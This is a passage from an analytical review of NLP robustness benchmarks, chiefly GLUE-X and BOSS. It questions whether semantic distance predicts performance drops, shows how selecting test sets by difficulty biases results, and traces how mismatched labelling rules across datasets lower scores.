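The first term is the average similarity between two sentences from the source dataset, and the second is the same for the test set. The third subtracts twice the average similarity between a sentence from one dataset and a sentence from the other. For example, if the averages within the datasets are 0.8 and 0.7 and the average across them is 0.5, the result is 0.8 + 0.7 − 1.0 = 0.5. If the average across them is 0.75 instead, sentences from different datasets are about as similar as sentences from the same one, and the result is 0. Yang and colleagues repeated the sampling several times and averaged the results. They don't name the kernel, so their values can only be compared with each other.

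The second measure is word overlap, which is 1 when two datasets have the same words. It captures surface similarity, while MMD is meant to capture similarity in meaning. The table lists both, starting with the task on which ELECTRA-large lost the most points.

| Source dataset | MMD | Word overlap | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Grammar Test 0.23 | 0.28 | 36.5 |
| MRPC | QQP 1.3, Twitter 1.1 | 0.14, 0.20 | 22.6 |
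| QNLI | NewsQA 0.20 | 0.39 | 13.2 |
| QQP | MRPC 1.3, Twitter 0.66 | 0.16, 0.11 | 12.6 |
| MNLI | Mismatched 0.037, SNLI 0.56, SICK 2.0 | 0.097, 0.18, 0.02 | 12.4 |
| RTE | SciTail 0.48, HANS 2.6 | 0.24, 0.014 | 9.7 |
| STS-B | SICK 1.3 | 0.14 | 6.9 |
| SST-2 | IMDB 2.4, Yelp 2.2, Amazon 2.3, Flipkart 1.1 | 0.12, 0.032, 0.011, 0.18 | 2.6 |

Yang and colleagues write that performance falls further as the distance between training and test data grows, and that CoLA is the hardest task because its test set differs most from the training data. Their measurements contradict this. CoLA's test set, the Grammar Test, is the third-closest to its training data among the 16 pairs by MMD and the second-closest by word overlap, yet it produces by far the largest drop. The sentiment datasets are among the most distant and produce the smallest drops.

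This makes sense because both measures compare only the texts, so they can reflect differences in P(X) but not in P(Y|X), the rule that links text to label. They can also miss the part of the text that determines the label. "Yes, there is" and "Yes, there isn't" share nearly all their words and probably have similar representations, but only the first is a correct answer in the exam. In sentiment classification, very different texts can share the words that determine the label. A long Amazon review of a blender has little in common with a short sentence about a film, but "terrible" is negative in both.

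Distance might still predict the drop within one task, where the labels and difficulty vary less. Readers can't check this from the published results, which give only one OOD score per task. For example, the results don't show whether MNLI models did worse on SICK (distance 2.0) than on the mismatched genres (0.037).

Measuring the shift first would also have helped in choosing datasets. By this measure, the mismatched part of MNLI is hardly shifted (0.037), and averaging it with SNLI and SICK may make the models look more robust than they would on those two datasets alone.

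### Comparing the words that models and people rely on

A model can get the right answer for the wrong reason, so Yang and colleagues also examined which words influence its decisions. They call the words that support a label its rationale. Two annotators marked rationales in 6,000 reviews each from IMDB, Yelp and Amazon, choosing only adjectives, adverbs, nouns and verbs. The annotators agreed well, with F1 scores between 0.840 and 0.874. For NLI, Yang and colleagues used e-SNLI, an existing dataset with human explanations.

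To find a model's rationale, they removed a phrase p of at most three tokens from the text and measured how much the model's score s for the correct label changed:

φ(p) = E[ s(text) − s(text without p) ]

E denotes an average over texts that contain the phrase, so the result depends less on any one context. In "This movie was so unbelievably bad", removing "movie" should change little and removing "bad" should change a lot. Precision is the share of the words the model relied on that people also marked, and recall is the share of the words people marked that the model also relied on.

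The overlap was low and had little to do with performance. On the reviews, ELECTRA-small had the highest F1 score, at 20.54, and RoBERTa-large had the lowest, at 11.45, although RoBERTa-large was the third-best model overall on the shifted test sets. On e-SNLI, RoBERTa-large came second with 34.89, but all the models scored between 30.93 and 34.98. Yang and colleagues suggest that the overlap depends largely on the dataset and is higher on e-SNLI because the texts are shorter.

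GLUE-X presents the overlap between model and human rationales as a measure of how far a model can be trusted, but the overlap partly reflects how many words the method selects. ELECTRA-small has a precision of 15.17% and a recall of 42.48%, so its rationales are nearly three times as long as the human ones. A longer rationale includes more of the human words by chance. If the same model can come last on reviews and second on NLI, a builder shouldn't use rationale overlap in place of a shifted test set.

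### Natural and purpose-built sets in one score

Most of the shifted sets in GLUE-X come from reviews, questions or tweets that people wrote. The exception is HANS, which was built to expose shortcuts. GLUE-X combines HANS with SciTail, a set of science questions recast as NLI, into a single score for RTE.

Suppose a model gets 90% on SciTail and 60% on HANS. Its average is 75% if both datasets count equally, but about 69% if every example counts equally, because HANS is more than twice as large. Neither average shows how well the model handles science texts or how heavily it relies on shortcuts. The paper doesn't make clear which average it uses within a task. The choice could matter a good deal for sentiment, where Amazon supplies 82% of the examples.

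The overall average has the same problem on a larger scale. It combines a 2.6-point drop on reviews with a 36.5-point drop on exam questions, so it doesn't show the size of either. Publishing the score for every pair, and leaving sets built to expose failures out of the average for natural ones, would fix this.

### Upkeep and use

Yang and colleagues set up a public leaderboard and wanted GLUE-X to be continuously maintained. It is unclear whether anyone still maintains the leaderboard. The GLUE-X repository on GitHub had 93 stars and two forks as of June 2025, which suggests some interest but few people building on the code.

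Researchers still use the original GLUE to test new fine-tuning methods. *Mixture of Latent Recursions for Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) reports results on seven of its tasks. *FlexLoRA* (2026), which also trains only a small number of added weights, covers the same eight tasks as GLUE-X and reports an average of 89.1 on GLUE's development sets, against 88.1 for a rival method. Its gains are largest on CoLA and RTE. These are ID scores, and every model in GLUE-X lost the most on CoLA, so it would be useful to test whether the CoLA gain holds on the Grammar Test. This would require no further training, because GLUE-X kept the GLUE training sets.

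## Choosing test sets by semantic distance and difficulty: BOSS

To build BOSS, Yuan and colleagues collected candidate datasets for each task, measured how similar the texts were and tested a fine-tuned model on every candidate before deciding which ones to keep. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, measured how far their test sets were from the training data only after choosing them. Yuan and colleagues also published figures for the candidates they rejected, so readers can check how much each criterion mattered. Similarity had very little influence on the final selection.

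### The selection procedure

The code repository for BOSS, *ood nlp*, lists three principles. The source dataset should teach a model enough to handle the task, the datasets for a task should come from diverse distributions, and the shifts should be challenging. As a procedure, this becomes:

1. Gather candidate datasets for the task.
2. Choose a large and diverse one as the source dataset.
3. Allow at most one shifted test set per text source, and none from the same text source as the source dataset.
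4. Discard candidates whose texts are too similar to the source dataset.
5. Fine-tune a model on the source dataset, test it on the remaining candidates and keep the three on which it does worst.

Yuan and colleagues considered 36 datasets: seven for sentiment, five for NER and eight for each of the other tasks. They searched for candidates on Papers with Code, a website that catalogued datasets and results, and made one dataset themselves.

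BOSS sometimes puts diversity ahead of size when choosing a source dataset. For natural language inference, it uses MNLI, which has about 393,000 training pairs, rather than SNLI, which has about 549,000. MNLI covers ten genres of written and spoken English, while SNLI's premises are all image captions. For toxicity, BOSS uses Civil Comments, the only candidate with more than 10,000 examples per class. Civil Comments also distinguishes six kinds of toxicity and 24 targeted identities. For question answering, BOSS considers only datasets made from Wikipedia, on the assumption that Wikipedia covers the most knowledge, and uses the largest, SQuAD.

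The model for the last step was T5-base for four of the tasks and DeBERTa-base for NER. (The captions of the results name the large versions, but the same scores reappear later in the paper as results for the base versions.)

### The semantic similarity score

Yuan and colleagues measured similarity with SimCSE. Like the models behind the GLUE-X distances, it represents each text as a list of numbers, called an embedding. One version learns from unlabelled sentences. It encodes each sentence twice, with different parts of the network switched off at random, and learns to bring the two embeddings together while keeping them apart from those of other sentences. Another learns from NLI data, and moves the embedding of a premise closer to that of a hypothesis it entails and away from that of one it contradicts.

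The score takes three steps. SimCSE encodes each text in datasets A and B. The embeddings in each dataset are then averaged, giving one list of numbers per dataset, μ_A and μ_B. The score is the cosine of the angle between these two averages, times 100:

s(A, B) = 100 × (μ_A · μ_B) / (‖μ_A‖ ‖μ_B‖)

Two averages that point in the same direction have a score of 100, and two at right angles have a score of 0. The score can also be negative, as it is for the image captions in SNLI and the legal contracts in ContractNLI (−7.17).

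Because the score compares average embeddings, two datasets can get the maximum score even when their individual texts differ. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and half of a source dataset consisted of phone reviews at (1, 0) and the other half of cookbook reviews at (0, 1). The average is (0.5, 0.5). If every text in a test set lies at (0.71, 0.71), the two averages point in the same direction and the score is 100, but the cosine between any test text and any source text is only about 0.71.

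The score can also indicate a severe shift when the source dataset contains close matches for every test text. Suppose the source dataset has 90% phone reviews and 10% cookbook reviews, and the test set has 10% and 90%. The averages are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), so the score is 22, but a model that had learned to judge both kinds of review would lose no accuracy on the test set.

The similarity scores also depend on which text goes into the encoder. Yuan and colleagues encoded only the premises for NLI, not the hypotheses, and only the passages for question answering. A dataset with the same passages as SQuAD but far harder questions would therefore score as almost identical to SQuAD. The team used the version of SimCSE trained on unlabelled text because the other version had been trained on NLI datasets, which might have biased the scores.

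### Sentiment as an example

The source dataset for sentiment combines Amazon reviews from 29 product categories. Yuan and colleagues kept only reviews with one, three or five stars, as negative, neutral and positive examples, and sampled 10,000 of each for training. The fine-tuned model had these results:

| Dataset | Texts | Similarity to Amazon | Accuracy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Product reviews | 100 | 90.94 | Source dataset |
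| DynaSent | Sentences collected to mislead sentiment models | 57.30 | 47.38 | Kept |
| IMDb | Film reviews | 36.67 | 92.69 | Rejected |
| SST | Film reviews | 33.70 | 75.16 | Kept |
| SemEval | Tweets | 24.74 | 49.90 | Kept |

The other two candidates were DSC, which consists of Amazon reviews, and a dataset of Yelp reviews, which the paper also describes as product reviews. The rule about text sources is enough to exclude both.

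IMDb and SST both contain film reviews, so BOSS includes only SST, the harder of the two. They are almost equally similar to Amazon, but the model scored 17.5 points higher on IMDb than on SST, partly because IMDb has no neutral class. It also scored higher on IMDb than on held-out Amazon reviews.

DynaSent is the closest of these datasets to Amazon, but the model did worst on it. The 2025 survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* gives a reason when it describes DynaSent as a dataset generated with adversarial methods to contain examples that ordinary sentiment models might misclassify. Such examples can be about the same products and restaurants as any other review. Without DynaSent, accuracy falls as similarity falls, from IMDb to SST to SemEval, as one would expect.

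### The 20 datasets and the rejected candidates

The table below shows the outcome for all five tasks. Each source dataset is followed by its ID score, and every other dataset by its similarity to the source dataset and then the fine-tuned model's score on it. Scores are accuracy for sentiment, toxicity and NLI, and F1 for NER and question answering.

| Task | Source dataset | Shifted test sets | Rejected candidates |
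|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Amazon (90.94) | DynaSent 57.30 / 47.38; SemEval 24.74 / 49.90; SST 33.70 / 75.16 | IMDb 36.67 / 92.69; DSC; Yelp |
| Toxicity | Civil Comments (87.15) | AdvCivil 95.17 / 57.47; Implicit Hate 69.05 / 63.77; ToxiGen 62.09 / 68.83 | AbuseAnalyzer 79.60 / 74.41; HSOL 50.96 / 75.98; Hate Speech 66.89 / 80.43; OLID 76.20 / 85.00 |
| NLI | MNLI (89.40) | ANLI 16.27 / 36.19; ContractNLI 3.62 / 37.06; WANLI 85.23 / 63.32 | CB 68.11 / 63.40; DocNLI 34.91 / 75.67; BioNLI 2.28 / 77.63; SNLI 47.42 / 87.32 |
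| NER | Few-NERD (79.89) | WNUT 45.74 / 45.45; E-NER 42.29 / 48.01; CoNLL 73.76 / 69.10 | CrossNER 87.47 / 66.63 |
| Question answering | SQuAD (93.14) | SearchQA 69.22 / 37.47; AdvQA 96.29 / 51.19; NewsQA 51.98 / 63.77 | Natural Questions 73.50 / 64.54; TriviaQA 75.72 / 73.15; HotpotQA 72.99 / 74.08; SQuAD Shifts 42.83 / 89.02 |

Some of the shifted test sets differ from the source dataset mainly in where the texts come from. E-NER contains legal texts, WNUT social media posts and CoNLL news from Reuters, while NewsQA has questions about CNN articles. Another six of the 15 sets are adversarial or synthetic and hard by design. Yuan and colleagues wanted an adversarial dataset for each language-understanding task, so they chose ANLI, AdvQA and DynaSent, and made AdvCivil by adding typos and distracting sentences to Civil Comments. ToxiGen consists of machine-generated statements, and crowdworkers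 and a language model produced WANLI together.

Three of the six are exceptions to the similarity rule. AdvCivil scores 95.17, AdvQA 96.29 and WANLI 85.23, all far above candidates that the same rule removed. Yuan and colleagues kept them because each derives from the source dataset, so high similarity is expected. The texts are still similar to the source, though, whatever the reason. A better defence would be that these sets test a kind of shift that the score doesn't measure, since someone can make a text much harder without changing its subject. In that case, a builder should select such sets under a separate rule and report them separately.

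Even apart from the exceptions, no single similarity cutoff fits the decisions. Natural Questions (73.50) and SNLI (47.42) were rejected as too similar, but CoNLL (73.76) and NewsQA (51.98) were kept with higher scores. Scores from different tasks are not fully comparable, especially for NLI, which used a different encoder, so a separate cutoff for each task could be reasonable. The builder should set each cutoff before seeing how the model performs.

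The procedure also does little to limit how similar the shifted test sets are to one another. Implicit Hate and ToxiGen have a mutual similarity of 79.79, higher than the 76.20 between OLID and Civil Comments that ruled out OLID. The toxicity average therefore counts two rather similar tests as if they were independent.

Yuan and colleagues made the remaining choices by difficulty. They kept only one of HSOL and Implicit Hate because both consist of tweets. HSOL is further from Civil Comments, but they chose Implicit Hate because its toxicity is harder to recognize. They then dropped Hate Speech, a set of posts from the white-supremacist forum Stormfront, because the model still had over 80% accuracy on it.

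Choosing the three candidates with the lowest scores, regardless of similarity, would have produced the same test sets for toxicity, NLI and question answering. For NER, it would have selected CrossNER instead of CoNLL. CrossNER shares its text source, Wikipedia, with Few-NERD, which is a good reason to leave it out. But the model scored lower on CrossNER (66.63) than on CoNLL (69.10), so the performance drop doesn't support leaving it out, although Yuan and colleagues say it does.

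### Whether distance predicts difficulty

If more distant texts were harder, the two criteria would mostly select the same datasets, and a builder could estimate difficulty without training a model. The published figures allow a simple test. Rank the candidates for a task by similarity to the source dataset, rank them again by the model's score, and compare the two orders. If d is the difference between a dataset's two ranks and n the number of datasets, Spearman's rank correlation is

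ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

It is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and about 0 if they are unrelated. If distance made datasets harder, ρ would be clearly positive. For question answering, with rank 1 for the lowest value, the working is:

| Dataset | Similarity to SQuAD | F1 | Similarity rank | F1 rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD Shifts | 42.83 | 89.02 | 1 | 7 | 36 |
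| NewsQA | 51.98 | 63.77 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| SearchQA | 69.22 | 37.47 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| HotpotQA | 72.99 | 74.08 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Natural Questions | 73.50 | 64.54 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| TriviaQA | 75.72 | 73.15 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| AdvQA | 96.29 | 51.19 | 7 | 2 | 25 |

The last column adds up to 72, so ρ = 1 − 432/336 = −0.29. The same calculation for the other tasks gives:

| Task | Datasets | Σd² | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
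| NER | 4 | 4 | 0.60 |
| Sentiment | 6 | 22 | 0.37 |
| NLI | 7 | 54 | 0.04 |
| Question answering | 7 | 72 | −0.29 |
| Toxicity | 7 | 74 | −0.32 |

These samples are very small. With seven datasets, ρ would have to be above 0.79 or below −0.79 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and with four datasets, a ρ of 0.60 is almost no evidence of a relationship. A moderate relationship is still possible, but these results show that the similarity score can't replace testing a model, at least on these candidates.

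The negative values come mostly from the adversarial sets. Without AdvCivil, ρ for toxicity rises from −0.32 to 0.09, and without AdvQA, ρ for question answering rises from −0.29 to −0.09. Similarity and difficulty therefore appear unrelated among the remaining datasets.

For question answering, a plausible explanation is that the similarity score covers the passages, but much of the difficulty lies in the questions. SQuAD Shifts uses the same question-writing procedure as SQuAD, but takes its passages from the New York Times, Reddit and Amazon as well as Wikipedia. It is the least similar dataset and by far the easiest. AdvQA, the most similar dataset, is the second hardest. It builds on SQuAD itself, but people wrote its questions to expose the weaknesses of trained models.

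The model also scored very differently on SearchQA (37.47) and TriviaQA (73.15), even though their similarity to each other is 94.17 and their passages are about equally long. SearchQA takes its questions from an archive of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, whose clues are phrased as statements. A model that has only seen SQuAD's ordinary questions may have trouble with that format, and an encoder that reads only the passages cannot detect the difference.

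In NLI, length may explain some of the difficulty. The contracts in ContractNLI are nearly 90 times as long as MNLI's premises, and the model's accuracy on ContractNLI was only 37.06%. BioNLI is even further from MNLI in meaning, yet accuracy was 77.63%. BioNLI's premises are also much longer than MNLI's, though far shorter than the contracts, and it has only two labels, which makes guessing easier. The similarity score does not separate these influences.

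### Other measures of distance

Pokharel and Agrawal (2023), in *Estimating Semantic Similarity between In-Domain and Out-of-Domain Samples*, looked for a better measure of semantic similarity by comparing four on 12 datasets, three for each of four tasks. They fine-tuned BERT-base on each dataset, tested it on all three datasets for that task, and checked whether performance rose with similarity.

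One measure was the average cosine between individual texts, instead of the cosine between two averages. In the example with phone and cookbook reviews, this gives the test set at (0.71, 0.71) a similarity of 0.71, so it no longer looks identical to the source dataset. But random pairs of texts from the source dataset have an average cosine of only 0.5, because half of them combine a phone review with a cookbook review. By this measure, the test set is more similar to the source dataset than the source dataset is to itself. Maximum mean discrepancy, the measure in GLUE-X, avoids this by accounting for the similarity within each dataset.

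Another measure was the Wasserstein distance, which treats the texts as points and calculates how far one set must move, on average, to match the other. In the same example, each test text must move about 0.77 to reach either the phone reviews or the cookbook reviews, so the measure detects the difference. However, the distance is also large when only the proportions of two familiar topics change. The remaining measures were MAUVE, which other researchers had designed to compare machine-written with human text, and the Jensen-Shannon distance between probability distributions.

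Pokharel and Agrawal found the Wasserstein distance the most consistent measure. It had the expected relationship with performance for 10 of the 12 source datasets under one correlation coefficient and for 9 under another. The average cosine matched it under the second coefficient, and Jensen-Shannon distance did worst.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Each correlation seems to rest on only three test sets, and one of them is the held-out part of the source dataset, which is naturally similar and easy. A measure could therefore produce a strong correlation just by distinguishing that set from the other two. Pokharel and Agrawal also estimated each similarity from only 20 randomly chosen texts per dataset.

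Some of their performance figures also look wrong. After training on IMDb, the model classified only 17% of SST-2 correctly. The test set was balanced between two classes, so random guessing would give 50%, and reversing every answer the model gave would give 83%. The most likely explanation is that the code for "positive" in one dataset meant "negative" in the other. The figures for models trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDb and Yelp, and for the model trained on Yelp and tested on SST-2, have the same problem.

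More recent theory suggests that a better measure may not be enough. *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a very small attention model that learns linear regression from examples in its prompt. Every training input is one of K feature vectors of length 1, v₁, ..., v_K, all at right angles to one another. The test inputs come from a different set of such vectors, u₁, ..., u_K. Distance here is the angle between the spaces spanned by the two sets. If those spaces are at right angles, the model's predictions are no better than guesses.

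The converse fails, however. How strongly the model focuses on the right feature u_k depends on

α_k = c (‖projection of u_k onto the training space‖² − ⟨u_k, v̄⟩²), with v̄ = (v₁ + ... + v_K)/√K

where c is a positive constant that results from training. If the two spaces coincide, the distance is zero and the first term in the brackets is 1. Now let u_k be equal to v̄, which points in the direction of the average training vector. The second term is then also 1, so α_k is 0. The corresponding weights for the wrong features are 0 too, and the model spreads its attention evenly over all K features. It is reduced to guessing on an input that matches the training average exactly.

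Deng and colleagues conclude that the error depends on how each test feature relates to each training feature, and that the distance between the spaces is not enough to determine it. They studied a single attention layer, which is far simpler than BERT or T5, and their features are not SimCSE embeddings. But if one distance can't determine the error even when every feature is known, there is little reason to expect the distance between the average embeddings of two text datasets to determine it.

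Distance is still useful for describing a test because it can reveal that a supposedly new dataset is nearly a copy of the source. But BOSS used test scores to identify challenging datasets. On similarity alone, SQuAD Shifts would have been the obvious choice for question answering. Later descriptions of BOSS sometimes overstate the role of distance, as when Dimitriadis and colleagues write that it uses semantic similarity to construct maximally challenging splits.

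### What selecting for difficulty does to the results

IMDb illustrates why Yuan and colleagues objected to the easy dataset pairs in earlier studies. A model trained on Amazon reviews loses no performance on IMDb, so there is no loss for a robustness method to reduce, and the test can't distinguish an excellent method from a useless one. A test of robustness methods therefore needs datasets on which plain fine-tuning fails.

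Such a test cannot also estimate how much a model's score typically drops when the texts come from a different source. The table uses published figures to show how much the average drop, in points, varies for the same fine-tuned model under three selection rules.

| Task | All seven candidates | The three least similar | The three in BOSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 14.9 | 12.1 | 23.8 |
| NLI | 26.5 | 39.1 | 43.9 |
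| Question answering | 28.4 | 29.7 | 42.3 |

Selecting test sets only for distance would have produced a drop half as large as the one in BOSS for toxicity, and a drop close to the average across all candidates for question answering. NLI is the exception, because ANLI and ContractNLI are both very different from MNLI and very hard.

The average over all candidates is not the typical loss either, because it depends on which datasets people happened to publish. For toxicity, it includes one that Yuan and colleagues made to be difficult. To estimate a typical loss, a builder would have to define the texts on which people will use the model and sample from those. This matters when using BOSS to judge whether older studies underestimated the loss.

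Selecting test sets with a single model adds a smaller distortion. Suppose models lose 20 points on average on each of five test sets, but model A loses 12, 16, 20, 24 and 28. If a builder keeps the three sets on which model A loses most, model A's average loss will be 24 points. Another model with unrelated strengths and weaknesses should lose only about 20 on the same three sets, so it will look more robust than model A entirely because of the selection.

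BOSS is open to this distortion because it reuses the scores that guided the selection as the plain fine-tuning baseline when it compares robustness methods. If a low score was partly due to bad luck in one training run, any other method will look slightly better by comparison. The effect is probably modest. In toxicity, the hardest rejected candidate scored 5.6 points above the easiest set in BOSS, which is a large gap for chance variation in training. The margins are smaller elsewhere. CB and WANLI differ by 0.08 points, and CB has only 306 examples, so its score has a margin of error of about five points either way. The two could easily have ranked in the opposite order with another model.

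Builders can avoid most of these problems without giving up hard tests. They could use several different models to select the test sets, and take the baseline from a model that wasn't used in the selection. They could also include easy and moderate shifts, chosen before anyone has seen a score, and report the average for those separately from the average for the hard sets. Yuan and colleagues set a good example by publishing the results for rejected candidates, which are needed to calculate the effect of the selection.

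None of this helps if the datasets assign labels by different rules. Label-rule shift also lowers scores, so a procedure that keeps the lowest-scoring datasets will tend to favour those with mismatched labels.

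## Checking that labels mean the same thing in both datasets

Label-rule shift can come from differences in annotation guidelines, the instructions that tell annotators what each label means. If the guidelines differ between two datasets, part of the drop in performance comes from disagreement between annotators.

GLUE-X and BOSS use the same label names for both datasets in each pair, converting labels where necessary. But a class called "neutral" or "toxic" can cover different kinds of text in two datasets.

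### What the labels mean in each task

In the sentiment part of BOSS, the meaning of "neutral" depends on how each dataset was made. For Amazon, it means a three-star review. For SST, Yuan and colleagues divided the sentence scores, which run from 0 to 1, into five equal bands and kept the lowest as negative, the middle one (0.4 to 0.6) as neutral and the highest as positive. For SemEval and DynaSent, they kept the existing neutral label without defining it.

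These choices can put very different texts in the same class. A typical three-star review might read "Great sound, but the strap broke in a week", while a neutral tweet might be "The shop opens at nine", which contains no opinion. Training a model to label mixed reviews "neutral" gives it little basis for applying that label to opening hours. The SST band could include both kinds of text. If a score averages several people's ratings, the band could also include sentences on which they disagreed, since ratings of 0.1 and 0.9 average 0.5.

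Civil Comments, the source dataset for toxicity, defines toxicity more broadly than some of the test sets do. A comment in Civil Comments counts as toxic if its toxicity score is at least 0.5. In Implicit Hate, Yuan and colleagues count implicit and explicit hate as toxic and everything else as benign. "You're an idiot, learn to read" is toxic by most definitions, but it isn't hate speech because it doesn't attack anyone as a member of a group. A model that flags it follows the Civil Comments rule but gets the Implicit Hate item wrong.

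The table compares the candidate datasets whose texts people posted online. It includes sets that BOSS rejected.

| Dataset | What BOSS counts as toxic | Accuracy of the model trained on Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|
| OLID | Offensive posts | 85.00 |
| HSOL | Hate speech and other offensive posts | 75.98 |
| Hate Speech | Hate speech | 80.43 |
| AbuseAnalyzer | Hateful posts | 74.41 |
| Implicit Hate | Implicit and explicit hate | 63.77 |

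Accuracy averages 80.5% on the two datasets with the broader definition and 72.9% on the three limited to hate. This is only weak evidence that the definition affects accuracy, because there are just five datasets and they also differ in topic and style. Still, it is a reason to doubt that harder texts explain the whole 12-point difference between HSOL and Implicit Hate.

Preprocessing can also remove the text that justified a label. Yuan and colleagues removed hashtags, emoji, usernames and links from the toxicity datasets. If the only hateful part of a post was its hashtag, the remaining text is harmless but keeps the label "toxic". A builder should therefore check the labels against the text that the model receives.

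AdvCivil is the best protected against these problems. Its texts are edited versions of Civil Comments texts, so the original labels should still apply, and three annotators removed examples whose labels no longer fit.

Named entity recognition requires the most conversion, because each dataset has its own list of entity types. Few-NERD, the source dataset, has eight broad types, CoNLL has four and WNUT has six. Yuan and colleagues wrote the mappings by hand. For WNUT, they mapped corporations and groups to organizations, and creative works to art. They mapped the legal entities in E-NER to "miscellaneous". If that includes courts, a model that labels a court as an organization is marked wrong for a reasonable answer. In CrossNER, which they later rejected, they mapped songs to art but albums to products.

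No mapping can restore names that annotators never marked. WNUT has no type for events. Suppose a test set contains 100 names of the types in its guidelines and 20 names of events, which its annotators left unmarked. A model that finds all 120 correctly has 100 answers that count as right and 20 that count as wrong. Its F1 score is

2 × 100 / (120 + 100) = 0.91

so it loses 9 points without making a mistake under its own rule.

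It is also unclear which entity types the BOSS scores refer to. Yuan and colleagues write that they converted every dataset to CoNLL's four types to compare the candidates, but used Few-NERD's eight types in their other experiments. Yet the scores for Few-NERD and all three of its test sets are identical to two decimal places in both cases, which would be very unlikely if the types had changed. The choice matters because a stadium, for example, is a "building" under Few-NERD's eight types but becomes "miscellaneous" under the four, although CoNLL's annotators could reasonably have called it a location.

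In NLI, the number of labels affected which datasets looked easy. BOSS leaves out BioNLI and DocNLI because the model lost relatively little performance on them, but both have only two labels, "entailed" and "not entailed". To score a three-label model on them, a researcher would normally count "neutral" and "contradiction" as the same answer. Confusing the two would then lower the model's score on ANLI, ContractNLI and WANLI, but not on BioNLI or DocNLI. Merging the two labels in all five datasets would make the comparison fairer without requiring new data.

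BioNLI's class proportions may matter too. BioNLI alters true conclusions in nine different ways to produce "not entailed" examples. If every true conclusion had nine altered versions, a model that always answered "not entailed" would be right 90% of the time.

In question answering, annotators can differ over where an answer begins and ends. If the expected answer is "1932" and the model copies "in 1932", its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1, so its F1 for that question is 0.67. A model that consistently marks longer answers can therefore appear to lack understanding.

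The paraphrase tasks in GLUE-X have a similar problem, since Yang and colleagues test models trained on MRPC's news sentences with QQP's questions, and vice versa. Two questions can reasonably count as duplicates if one answer would satisfy both askers, even when the details differ, as in "How do I learn to swim at 40?" and "What is the best way for an adult to learn to swim?" In a news report, changing "a man of 40" to "an adult" loses a fact, so a strict annotator might reject the pair.

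### How much of the gap between IMDb and SST could come from labels

The two film review datasets in the BOSS selection, IMDb and SST, show how hard it is to explain a drop in performance using only total scores. Their semantic similarity score is 84.62, yet the model trained on Amazon reviews scored 92.69% on IMDb and 75.16% on SST, a gap of 17.5 points. IMDb has no neutral class, and its reviews have about 230 words each, against about 19 per item in SST.

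To see what the neutral class could contribute, suppose that a third of the SST test items are neutral. (The actual share must differ slightly, because the set has 1,067 items, which is not divisible by three.) Let n be the model's accuracy on the neutral items and p its accuracy on the others. Then

75.16 = n/3 + 2p/3

Many combinations of n and p satisfy this equation:

| Accuracy on neutral SST items | Accuracy on positive and negative SST items | Remaining gap to IMDb, in points |
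|---|---|---|
| 40.1 | 92.7 | 0 |
| 50 | 87.7 | 5 |
| 60 | 82.7 | 10 |
| 70 | 77.7 | 15 |

The neutral class accounts for the entire gap if the model gets 40% of the neutral items right, but for only about 2.5 points of it if the model gets 70% right.

The high score on Amazon doesn't rule out the first possibility. Yuan and colleagues balanced the classes in the Amazon training data but don't describe doing so for the test data, and online reviews tend to be favourable. If only 8% of the test reviews had three stars, a model with 40% accuracy on these and 95.4% on the rest would score 91% overall, almost exactly the published result.

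Text length could also explain the whole gap. If each clue in a review points to the right label 75% of the time, clues are independent, and the model follows the majority, then the model is right 75% of the time with one clue and 93% of the time with seven. Clues in a real review are not independent, so this exaggerates the benefit of length, but a model may still do better on IMDb just because the reviews there are longer.

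Separating these explanations takes a few measurements:

- Score the positive and negative SST items separately from the neutral ones. This gives p and n.
- Score both datasets again with the answer "neutral" unavailable, so that the model has to choose between positive and negative. This removes errors caused by having a third option.
- Cut IMDb reviews down to about 19 words and have people label the excerpts. The original labels won't do, because a positive review may contain the sentence "I expected to hate this".
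- Ask people how many stars the author of each SST sentence would probably have given. This tests whether SST's middle band matches Amazon's three-star class.

The first two need only the model and the existing labels. The BOSS code page, *ood nlp*, has scripts for processing the datasets and training the models, so anyone with the hardware could run them.

### Evidence from studies across datasets

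Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018), in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, came close to separating the effect of changing the text from the effect of changing the labelling. They trained six models and tested them on three datasets. SNLI and MNLI have different kinds of text but very similar annotation instructions. SNLI and SICK both draw on image captions, but people wrote SNLI's sentence pairs, whereas SICK's creators constructed theirs automatically.

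The table gives the accuracy of four of the models after training on SNLI. BiLSTM-max and ESIM are older neural networks, and ESIM + ELMo adds an early pretrained language model.

| Model | SNLI (ID) | MNLI: new genres, similar instructions | SICK: similar texts, different construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-max | 86.1 | 55.7 | 54.5 |
| ESIM | 88.0 | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| ESIM + ELMo | 88.6 | 64.2 | 56.7 |
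| BERT-base | 90.4 | 75.5 | 56.9 |

BERT lost about half as much accuracy as the older models on the new genres but did hardly any better than them on SICK, where all six models scored between 53.1% and 56.9%. Training BERT on SNLI and MNLI together raised its SICK accuracy only to 59.1%. This is the pattern to expect from label-rule shift, because a stronger model only applies the wrong rule more consistently.

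After looking at a small sample of errors, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis concluded that SICK seems to have a narrower notion of contradiction, closer to the logical one. Examples from SNLI and SICK support this. One SNLI pair has a premise about a man with a tattoo and the hypothesis "A man with no tattoos is getting a massage." It is labeled a contradiction, which makes sense only if both sentences are about the same man. A SICK contradiction pairs "There is no man wearing a black helmet and pushing a bicycle" with a sentence saying that there is one. These can't both be true of the same scene, no matter which man the second sentence describes.

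They did not relabel any pairs, so the size of the effect is unknown. Shortcuts that all six models share could also fail on SICK's artificial sentences. Similar instructions don't guarantee a small drop either, since the models trained on MNLI lost 3.6 to 11.1 points on SNLI. Still, the result is a reason for caution about GLUE-X, which tests NLI models by averaging their scores on SICK, SNLI and the mismatched part of MNLI.

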